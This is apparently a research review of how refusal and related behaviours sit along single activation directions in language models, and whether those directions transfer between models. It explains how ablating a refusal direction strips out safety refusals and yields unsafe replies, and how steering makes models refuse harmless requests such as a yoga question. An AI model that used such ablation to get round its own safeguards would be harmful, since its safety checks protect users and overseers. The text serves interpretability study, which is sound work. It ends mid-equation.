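# Refusal, Sycophancy and Persona Traits as Single Directions in Separately Trained Language Models

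## What it means for a behavior to have one direction, and for two models to share it

A large language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer until it can be used to predict the next token. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations, and they can read or change them while the model runs. Over the past few years, they have found that some broad behaviors each depend heavily on one direction in the space of activations. If they shift the activations along such a direction, the model starts to refuse requests, flatter the user, or play a villain, depending on the direction. If they remove the component along it, the behavior often fades.

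Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of thirteen open chat models. Other groups have reported similar results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for character traits. Saying that all these models have learned the same thing could mean two different things, and each needs different evidence. Each model may have its own direction that plays the same role, or a direction taken from one model may also work in another.

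### The residual stream and what researchers do to it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a learned table, and each layer adds the outputs of two components to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each token separately.

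x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector x into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The number of entries in x is the model's width, d. Widths of 4,096 and 5,120 are common.

A direction is a unit vector in this d-dimensional space. The search for directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this hypothesis, that some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all features do. A working refusal direction supports only the weak version.

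The usual way to get a direction is difference-in-means. The researcher collects activations at one layer and token position on examples that have a property (harmful requests, say) and on examples that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean of x with the property − mean of x without it

u = r / ‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, so u has length 1. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate r at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts.

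Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text:

x′ = x + αu

There is no standard unit for the strength α. Arditi and colleagues add r at its full length. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead scale the push to the length of the activation it acts on. This can be useful because activation lengths vary widely between models. At the layers they studied, they measured a typical length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a push of length 5 would be drastic in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

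Ablation takes away whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

To keep later layers from writing the component back, Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token.

A probe computes a score, s = w · x, for some vector w, without changing the model. Its AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property scores above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The vector w can be u itself, but a better detector usually gives less weight to dimensions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, which tilts w away from u. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe and the best steering direction differ in all three models they compared.

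### Sufficient, necessary, or merely correlated

To test whether a direction u is sufficient for refusal, researchers steer the model along u on requests it would normally answer. If it then refuses to give a soup recipe, the added activation along u was enough to cause the refusal. To test whether u is necessary, they ablate it on requests the model would normally refuse. If the refusals stop, they depended on the activation's component along u.

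A direction can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model had two separate mechanisms for refusal, each with its own direction. Steering along either direction would produce refusals, but ablating only one would leave the other mechanism working, so each direction would be sufficient but not necessary. A direction that the model uses to detect that the user is requesting something at all could be necessary but not sufficient, since ablating it would prevent refusals but strengthening it would not produce more. A probe with a high AUROC doesn't show that a direction is either necessary or sufficient, because the model may carry information that plays no part in the behavior.

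Both interventions need a control, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model's output. The control is a random direction applied at the same strength. Even if a direction passes both tests, other directions might too, because quite different vectors can sometimes steer a model equally well.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises a subtler objection to the evidence for a single refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues use the same vector for steering and ablation, and report both results as evidence for one direction. But their steering depends on the vector's length and sign, while ablation depends only on the line it lies on, so replacing u with −u in the ablation formula changes nothing. Yao and colleagues accept that each experiment is sound on its own. The distinction seems minor within one model, but it matters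 when a vector is transferred between models, because the transferred vector could have the wrong sign or length and still pass an ablation experiment.

### Why vectors from two models cannot be compared directly

The first obstacle is width. A vector with 4,096 entries has no cosine with a vector that has 5,120. (The cosine of two vectors measures the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed.)

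Even when two models have residual streams of equal width, their directions can't be compared directly, because the coordinates of the stream are close to arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking models, proved that any rotation can be applied to every activation in a trained transformer's d-dimensional residual stream while keeping the outputs exactly the same. The method rotates the embeddings and builds the same rotation into the weights that write to the stream. It builds the inverse rotation into the weights that read from the stream, and undoes the rotation once more before the final scores.

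Normalization rescales the stream before each layer uses it. The common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so it doesn't interfere with this step. An older form, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out one direction, so rotation would change the result, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the subtraction into the neighboring weights.

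In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a working model with 200 million parameters and multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's prediction error changed far less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds. Two models can therefore behave identically even though their refusal directions have a cosine of 0, or of −1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that the same construction can also rewrite a model at a larger width without changing its function.

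The bases of trained models are not completely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues ran the experiment because trained models do favor certain coordinates. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight separately. Comparing vectors entry by entry is still unlikely to work, since nothing obvious would make coordinate 300 in one model correspond to coordinate 300 in another that started from different random weights.

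One can safely compare quantities computed inside each model, such as the angle between two of its own directions. Yao and colleagues note that angles survive rotation, reflection and uniform scaling but not a general linear change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) that normalization rules out the general changes, because a layer that reads a normalized stream can compensate only for a rotation, a reflection or a uniform scaling. The angles are therefore real properties of what a single model computes. Whether two separately trained models have the same angles must be tested, and Murphy and Brostow say that normalization alone cannot guarantee that they do.

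### Four tests of sharing

A researcher who says that two models, A and B, share a direction might mean at least four things, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Runs the same extraction procedure in A and in B, and intervenes on each with its own direction | A shared kind of direction, weakly |
| Ordering | Scores the same items along each model's own direction and correlates the two sets of scores | A shared kind of direction, more strongly |
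| Mapping | Fits an alignment map from A to B on other texts, sends A's direction through it, and uses the result in B | A transferable direction, given the map |
| Copying | Puts A's vector into B unchanged | A transferable direction, with no map at all |

Recurrence only compares outcomes. Both models refuse when pushed along their own vectors, but the vector in A might track how dangerous a request sounds, while the vector in B might track how close the model is to apologizing. The researcher also chose the harmful and harmless prompts used to find the vectors, and if both models received the same prompts, some of the similarity in the results comes from the prompts.

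An ordering test tells us more because it compares many items, and it doesn't require aligning the models' coordinates. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in about 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. It then computed the principal components of these role vectors in each model, which are the directions along which the roles vary most. The first component runs from fantastical characters to roles that resemble the model's default assistant. The roles' cosines with this component correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The test can also fail, as it does on the third component, where the correlation is 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component is almost uncorrelated with either. A correlation of 0.92 is unlikely to arise by accident,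 but it does not show that Llama's vector would have any effect in Qwen.

For that one needs an alignment map. In its simplest form the researcher runs both models on the same texts, centers each set of activations on its average, and looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings them closest together:

choose R to minimize the sum of ‖Ra − b‖² over all texts

where a and b are the activations of A and B on the same text. This is a rotation map, also called a Procrustes map. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists what the method assumes: equal widths, a linear relation between the spaces, and known pairs of corresponding examples. The first is less strict than it sounds, since both Murphy and Brostow and Sadeghi and Becker use a version for unequal widths that matches as many dimensions as the two spaces allow. Alternatively one can fit an unrestricted linear map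 M, which may also stretch and shear.

With an unrestricted map, steering vectors and probes transfer by different rules. A steering vector r is a displacement in A's space, so the map M from A to B turns it into Mr. A probe w has to score B's activations. To do this, we translate them back into A's space with a second map N, fitted from B to A, and then apply the old probe. Since w · (Nx) = (Nᵀw) · x, the transferred probe is Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the two rules give the same vector when the map is a rotation.

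Murphy and Brostow tried the mapping test on word directions. For each word, they computed the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between models on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions for 300 other words, repeating this for 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models in five families. Then they steered the receiving model with the mapped directions and recorded how the probabilities of some 2,500 other words shifted. With a direction halfway through the network, these shifts correlated at 0.78 with those produced by the receiver's own direction. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs produced no correlation. A tendency to produce the word "elephant" is much narrower than a disposition to refuse, so this is evidence that the mapping test can succeed, but not that it will succeed for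 behaviors.

Murphy and Brostow report that rotation recovers 92% of what the best linear map achieves, but this ratio can be high even when both maps work poorly. When they transferred directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotation recovered about 84% of the best linear map's effect, but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own direction. The effect of B's own vector is a fairer baseline. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which found that a rotation map preserves much of the effect of steering, treats the native vector as an apparent upper bound for that reason.

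Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kornblith and colleagues that unrestricted linear maps can generally match one model's activations to another's, whatever the models have learned, if there are no more texts than dimensions. A mapping test therefore needs plenty of texts, and the map has to work on texts that weren't used to fit it.

Copying a vector unchanged from one model to another is the most demanding test, and it usually fails for models with separate origins. A successful copy also passes the mapping test, with the identity as the map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took separately trained monolingual models and used a sentence's activation in one to look up its counterpart in another. Comparing the activations directly picked out the right sentence 0.2% of the time, but after a single rotation this rose to 88.7%. The paper tested retrieval rather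 than steering, but the difference shows that a failed copy reveals little, since the vector may only have needed to be rotated first.

### An example in two dimensions

Two imaginary models, A and B, have residual streams with only two entries. Model A's residual stream averages (0, 0) on harmless requests and (2, 0) on harmful ones. Model B's averages (1, 1) on harmless requests and (1, 4) on harmful ones.

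Difference-in-means gives (2, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, so the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A quarter turn counterclockwise, which sends any point (p, q) to (−q, p), maps the first direction exactly onto the second, even though their cosine is 0 and comparing only the numbers would suggest that the two models have nothing in common here.

Ablating A's unchanged direction in B sets the first entry to zero, which moves the harmless mean to (0, 1) and the harmful mean to (0, 4). The difference between them is still (0, 3), so B can still use it as before. Ablating the rotated direction (0, 1) sets the second entry to zero, which moves both means to (1, 0) and removes the difference.

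Steering B with A's vector also requires the rotation. Adding A's vector (2, 0) unchanged moves B's harmless mean from (1, 1) to (3, 1), perpendicular to the line between B's two class means. Adding the rotated vector (0, 2) moves it to (1, 3), two thirds of the way to the harmful mean. It falls short because the two classes are further apart in B than in A, and rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length.

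The example is also a little too easy, because we chose the quarter turn knowing both refusal directions. Some rotation carries any direction in a space onto any other, so finding one doesn't show that the models share a refusal direction. We have to fit the map on something other than refusal. Say two neutral sentences about the weather, measured from each model's average activation, lie at (0, 1) and (1, 1) in A, and at (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) in B. The only linear map that fits both pairs is the quarter turn. If it also carries A's refusal direction onto B's, that is evidence that the models share the direction.

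With only the first sentence, a reflection would have fitted equally well and sent A's direction to (0, −1). Ablating that direction in B would still have worked perfectly, but steering with it would have pushed B toward harmless when the aim was harmful. This is a reason to want both experiments from anyone who claims a transfer.

### What cosine to expect by chance

Random directions in a plane often lie close together, but in 5,120 dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typical size 0.014. Rotating the space so that the first direction lies along a coordinate axis changes no angles, and it makes the cosine equal to the second direction's entry on that axis. The squares of the second direction's d entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√d, as Elhage and colleagues also note. For d = 5,120, this is about 0.014.

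Cosines of random pairs roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero with that standard deviation. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, and 0.2 is far beyond chance, though it may look small to a reader used to correlations.

I would be misleading, though, to treat 0.014 as the right baseline everywhere.

Real activations are not spread evenly over the space. They have the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied, and two unrelated vectors from one model can both point partly along those coordinates, which raises the cosine between them. Within a model, a better baseline is the cosine between directions for unrelated properties, extracted in the same way. Between separately trained models, the cosine of copied vectors is of little use because it tends to be near zero however much the models have in common.

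### How independent are the models?

A direction that turns up in two models is more impressive the less the models have in common to begin with.

Fine-tunes of one checkpoint, which start from the same saved weights and then receive different further training, are the least independent models to compare. They inherit a common basis, so a direction copied from one to another may work merely because the further training moved the weights only a little. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical persona components in Gemma 2 27B before and after its training as an assistant. This helps show when the components arise, but it hardly counts as finding them independently in a second model, especially as the researchers fed the earlier model answers written by the later one.

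Models of different sizes within one family are more independent, since they normally start from different random weights and often differ in width. But the same developer trains them, usually on much the same data and with a similar recipe for chat behavior. The thirteen models that Arditi and colleagues studied come from five families, two of which are successive generations of Meta's Llama. As evidence about whether refusal generally has one direction, the thirteen models are closer to five independent cases than to thirteen.

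Model families from different developers have heavily overlapping training data because the developers all collect text from the same web. Agreement among the models could therefore come from the shared text as easily as from how networks learn. The single-language models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* help distinguish these explanations because each learned from text in a different language.

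Models with different architectures are the most independent of the four, at least in how they are built. If a network that replaces attention with another mechanism has the same kind of direction, the details of attention can't explain it. But if that network was trained on the usual web text, shared training data remains a possible explanation. Murphy and Brostow's image classifiers differ from language models in their data. They are also transformers, but they were trained only on labeled images. Transfer was positive in all 437 pairings with language models, but weak.

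The 437 pairs come from 19 classifiers and 23 language models, and the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added. Sadeghi and Becker warn about this in their own results, where three models and two concepts give twelve ordered comparisons, and an oddity in one model affects many of them at once.

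## Refusal in thirteen chat models

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in thirteen chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen, two of Yi, two of Gemma, three of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse from example answers, while the Gemma and Llama models went through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

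Later work mostly suggests that refusal involves more than the "single" direction in the original paper's title. Other groups have found several working refusal directions in one model, and have argued that the activations encode harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

### Choosing a vector in each model

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from public collections and included a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as "Put together a memorial day speech".

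Software wraps each instruction to a chat model in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply. Each combination of layer and template token gives one difference-in-means vector, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates.

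To choose among the candidates, they used 32 further instructions of each type and a quick score. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens (for Gemma it is the "I" of "I cannot"). If p is the probability that the reply starts with one of them, the score is

log(p / (1 − p))

which is zero when a refusal is as likely as not. A candidate had to bring the average score on harmless instructions above zero when they added it. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode little more than the word "I". From the candidates that remained, they took the one whose ablation lowered the score on harmful instructions the most.

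| Model | Layer (of total) | Template token, counting from the end | Score on harmful requests, direction ablated | Score on harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 1 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 1 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 1 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 1 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 5 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 1 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
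| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 2 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 1 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 1 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 1 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 1 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 5 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 5 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

The ablation scores are far below zero in every model. Even the weakest, −4.2 in Qwen 72B, corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. The steering scores vary much more. Adding the vector makes refusal nearly certain in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 3 70B the probability is only about 53%, just above the threshold. These validation prompts therefore provide only weak evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal in one of the largest models.

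### The two tests

For the main ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from a separate collection, JailbreakBench, and let the models write full replies. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They also used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each reply's content was safe.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals across the thirteen models and led to unsafe replies. The paper plots most of these rates but gives exact figures for Llama 3 8B, where refusals fell from 95% to 1% and safe replies from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because a model can stop refusing and still give a harmless answer. For example, Llama 3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

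In the steering test, adding each model's vector while it responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions made the models start refusing these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Benchmark results suggest that ablation does not stop refusal simply by damaging the model. With the direction removed, accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic fell by less than one percentage point on average, though Qwen 7B lost more, including about six points in arithmetic. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was the consistent exception, and all thirteen models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that it covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics on which a model's caution affects its answers. They also checked whether ablation had only blocked stock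 refusal phrases, and found that Llama 3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked.

### What thirteen successes amount to

In both tests, the researchers used each vector only in the model it came from. They chose the layer and token separately for each model, and the chosen layers range from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the network. The study therefore examines whether refusal vectors recur across models. It did not test whether Gemma's vector would do anything in Qwen, with or without an alignment map.

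The closest thing to a transfer was a side experiment on four chat models and their base models, which are the same networks before training as assistants. The chat model's direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base model about as well as in the chat model. This suggests that training for refusal uses a direction that already exists in the base model. But the experiment only measured the base model's activations without intervening on them, and a chat model is hardly independent of its base model.

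The thirteen models come from five families but may amount to fewer than five independent cases. Qwen and Yi wrap the user's instruction in the same template, and all thirteen models open their refusals with the same few phrases. Those shared phrases could come from training on similar examples of refusals or from convention. All thirteen vectors also come from the same training prompts.

The best layer can sit at different relative depths in models from the same family. In Llama 2, it is 44%, 65% and 26% of the way through the network, from the smallest model to the largest. A direction appeared under both kinds of refusal training, so it isn't specific to preference optimization.

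### Several directions in one model

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They optimized a vector by gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, so that adding it would make a model refuse harmless prompts, while ablating it would remove refusals on harmful prompts and leave replies to harmless ones unchanged.

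The optimized vectors steered models toward refusal more effectively than the difference-in-means vectors, and ablating them had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means vector in Gemma 2 2B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimized vector lowered it to 51.4. Across the seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized vectors. The difference-in-means vectors in these models apparently capture some information that has little to do with refusal.

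They then searched for whole regions of working directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N and form every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

These combinations fill a cone. The λ's can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers optimized the b's so that every direction in the cone would pass the tests, and checked 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, although more of the sampled directions performed badly as the dimension grew.

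Five perpendicular directions could all work through a single mechanism. Suppose a model uses only one direction, u, and the search returns five perpendicular vectors, each with a cosine of 1/√5, about 0.45, with u. Steering along any of them pushes the model partly along u, so all five would produce refusals. Ablation is harder to explain this way, since ablating one of the five removes only a fifth of the activation along u. A single direction could account for the ablation results only if losing that fifth were enough to make the model answer instead of refusing.

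Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. They found a working direction at right angles to the difference-in-means vector and ablated each in turn. Ablating either one lowered the activation along the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

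Even under this standard they found several working directions. Ablating any one of them removed more refusals than ablating random vectors, though the effect weakened with each further direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together removed more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means vector. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that these vectors are versions of one direction.

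This is good evidence that intervening on more than one direction can control refusal in these models, but weaker evidence that the models normally use several mechanisms. The search was optimized to reproduce refusals and answers that the researchers had produced with the difference-in-means vector, so it favored other ways of reaching the same result. The researchers list these shared targets as a limitation. They also show that changing only the prompt text can lower the activation along one of the independent directions, so at least that one responds to ordinary input.

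### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline harmful requests, but it may also decline because it lacks information or can't do what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories concern safety or caution, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The other four are incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person.

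In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories is typically 0.4 to 0.6. It is 0.92 for hate speech and crimes, but only 0.13 for general safety and incomplete requests. The lowest cosine, −0.06, is between incomplete requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category have cosines above 0.95. If anything, these numbers overstate the similarity between categories, since ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting the average of prompts from the same harmless pool.

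Most of these cosines are far above chance, so the directions are clearly related, but they are also clearly not the same direction.

The researchers then steered each model along each of its eleven directions, using prompts chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates above 90%. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. The same pattern held in Llama and Qwen, except that Qwen's direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect. When steered along it, Qwen refused 50% of harmful and 47% of benign prompts.

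But much of this agreement comes from steering so strongly that the model refuses everything, which hides the differences between directions. At three fifths of full strength in Gemma, the direction for professional advice made the model refuse every benign prompt, while the one for incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' effects are distinguishable at moderate strength and become nearly identical only at high strength.

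The categories differ more clearly under ablation. Ablating a direction derived from safety prompts stopped Gemma from refusing any of the requests about crimes, hate speech and inappropriate topics. Gemma had refused every request in the four categories unrelated to safety, and after the ablation it still refused between 34% and 45% of them. The safety direction is therefore necessary for the first group of refusals but only partly responsible for the second.

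The reverse experiment, ablating each category's own direction, gives results that are hard to interpret. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions removed fewer than 5% of refusals across a mixed pool of prompts. The general safety direction, which came from the WildGuardMix collection, removed 2%, but a direction built from a different selection of 64 prompts in the same collection removed 76%. Because the results depend so heavily on the choice of prompts, a weak ablation in Gemma is little evidence of how many kinds of refusal the model has.

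The differences in style are easier to see. Joad and colleagues asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the humanizing direction, it answered that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand the question.

To test whether the directions reflect only the topics of the prompts used to build them, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different sort of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the intended kind, and two had none. This is modest evidence that the directions reflect more than topic.

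To explain how different directions can have such similar effects, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. At each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. That looks like a large shared core with smaller differences around it. However, their steering experiments with these features used only the top ten, so the overlap among the full lists may overstate how much the categories share.

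### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Their method can't distinguish between these possibilities. They dropped harmful prompts that a model was inclined to answer and harmless ones that it was inclined to refuse, so harmfulness and refusal always occur together in their validation and test data.

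Their steering examples fit both readings. Gemma 7B refused a request for a list of present continuous verbs on the grounds that this "would be illegal and unethical". Either the vector made the request seem harmful to the model, or it caused a refusal and the model then gave the usual reasons.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. Without the template tokens after the instruction, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2.

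At each position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless requests resembled more. At the end of the instruction, each resembled the average that matched its harmfulness. At the end of the template this reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

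That is a correlation, so they also ran a causal test. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by taking the difference in means at each position. Steering along either one can make the model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone don't distinguish them. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, as expected if the model now represented the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This difference is hard to explain if the two directions represent the same thing.

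They also found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests kept almost the same internal representation of harmfulness. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal could also explain an older disagreement. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that strings of text designed to prevent refusals barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that one such string strongly suppressed their direction in Qwen 1.8B. Both results would hold if Zou's group had measured harmfulness and Arditi's group had measured refusal.

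Joad and colleagues compared two directions in Gemma 2 9B. The first was the usual one, computed from refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones, and the second was computed from refused and answered benign prompts. Only refusal differs in the second contrast, so the two directions should be close if the usual one represents refusal in general. Their cosine was about 0.10, or 0.39 when the usual direction came from another dataset. This does not fit neatly with the work of Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that refusal should dominate at the token used, near the end of the template. The reason might be that Gemma was not among the three models Zhao and colleagues studied, or that benign prompts that a model refuses are unusual.

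In nine of the thirteen models, the selection procedure chose the last template token, where refusal dominated in the models that Zhao and colleagues examined. In Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models, it chose the fifth token from the end, which is the first token after the instruction and is next to the position where harmfulness dominated. Those three vectors may be closer to harmfulness directions than the others, so the thirteen may not all be directions of the same kind. No one has shown this, but the fact that the vectors passed the same two tests does not rule it out.

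### How far the complications recur

Each of these more complicated findings has appeared in more than one model. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones in all seven of their models, and Zhao and colleagues found the same division between the two token positions in all three of theirs. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing. But the models in the three newer studies all come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, which the original sample already included. As in the original tests, the studies derived each model's directions from that same model.

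The details vary more across models than the main results do. Cones in the larger Qwen models lose less performance as their dimension increases, while in Gemma 2 2B performance drops sharply beyond four dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider residual streams have room for more perpendicular directions. The grouping by refusal at the end of the template appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

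A stronger comparison could test whether the cosines of the 55 pairs among the eleven categories rank in the same order in each model, but Joad and colleagues report these cosines only for Gemma.

They do report refusal styles for all three models, using harmful prompts that each model already refused. For the seven directions that concern safety or caution, the most common style in every model was an appeal to safety or ethics. This agreement isn't surprising, since a model would normally refuse a harmful request that way. For each of the other four directions, the most common style was not the same in all three models. The humanizing direction made all of Gemma's refusals cite the model's own limits, while the most common refusal along the corresponding direction in Llama and Qwen still cited safety.

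## Carrying the refusal direction between different architectures

Arditi and colleagues never tried one model's refusal vector in another model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this between transformers and models that use little or no attention. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, answered 10.5% of harmful requests without any intervention, 41.5% when they ablated its own refusal direction, and 44.0% when they ablated a direction carried over from Llama 3.1 8B.

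They conclude that all these architectures share a single representation of refusal. The transfer into Falcon-Mamba is convincing, but the conclusion is less convincing because they aligned the models on harmful and harmless prompts, the same contrast that defines the refusal direction.

### Copying a vector without a map

The simplest transfer uses no alignment map. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues tried it with a diffusion language model in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Such a model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several passes. It can still be a transformer, but each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

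In the diffusion language models LLaDA 8B and LLaDA 1.5, ablating a difference-in-means refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0% and from 98% to 7%, respectively. A third model, MMaDA 8B, refused only 26% before ablation and 16% after. Directions computed at template tokens before the user's instruction worked about as well as those computed after it. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, those early tokens could not carry any information about the request. In LLaDA 8B, a direction computed from English prompts also cut refusals of Chinese ones from 97% to 1%.

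Shnaidman and colleagues put LLaDA 8B's refusal vector into Llama 3 8B unchanged and saw no measurable change in refusals or in the safety of the replies. They take this as a sign that the two architectures represent refusal differently. But copying a vector unchanged usually fails between ordinary transformers too if they were trained separately. When Bosco and Srinivasan compared refusal directions across their own models, the cosine was 0.01 without a map, about what chance would give, and 0.95 with a fitted map. The LLaDA experiment tested one vector in one other model, and it doesn't show whether the transfer would have worked with a map.

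### Falcon-Mamba and its residual stream

In place of attention, a state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it one token at a time. The core of each Falcon-Mamba layer is

h(t) = exp(Δ(t) A) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t) + D x(t)

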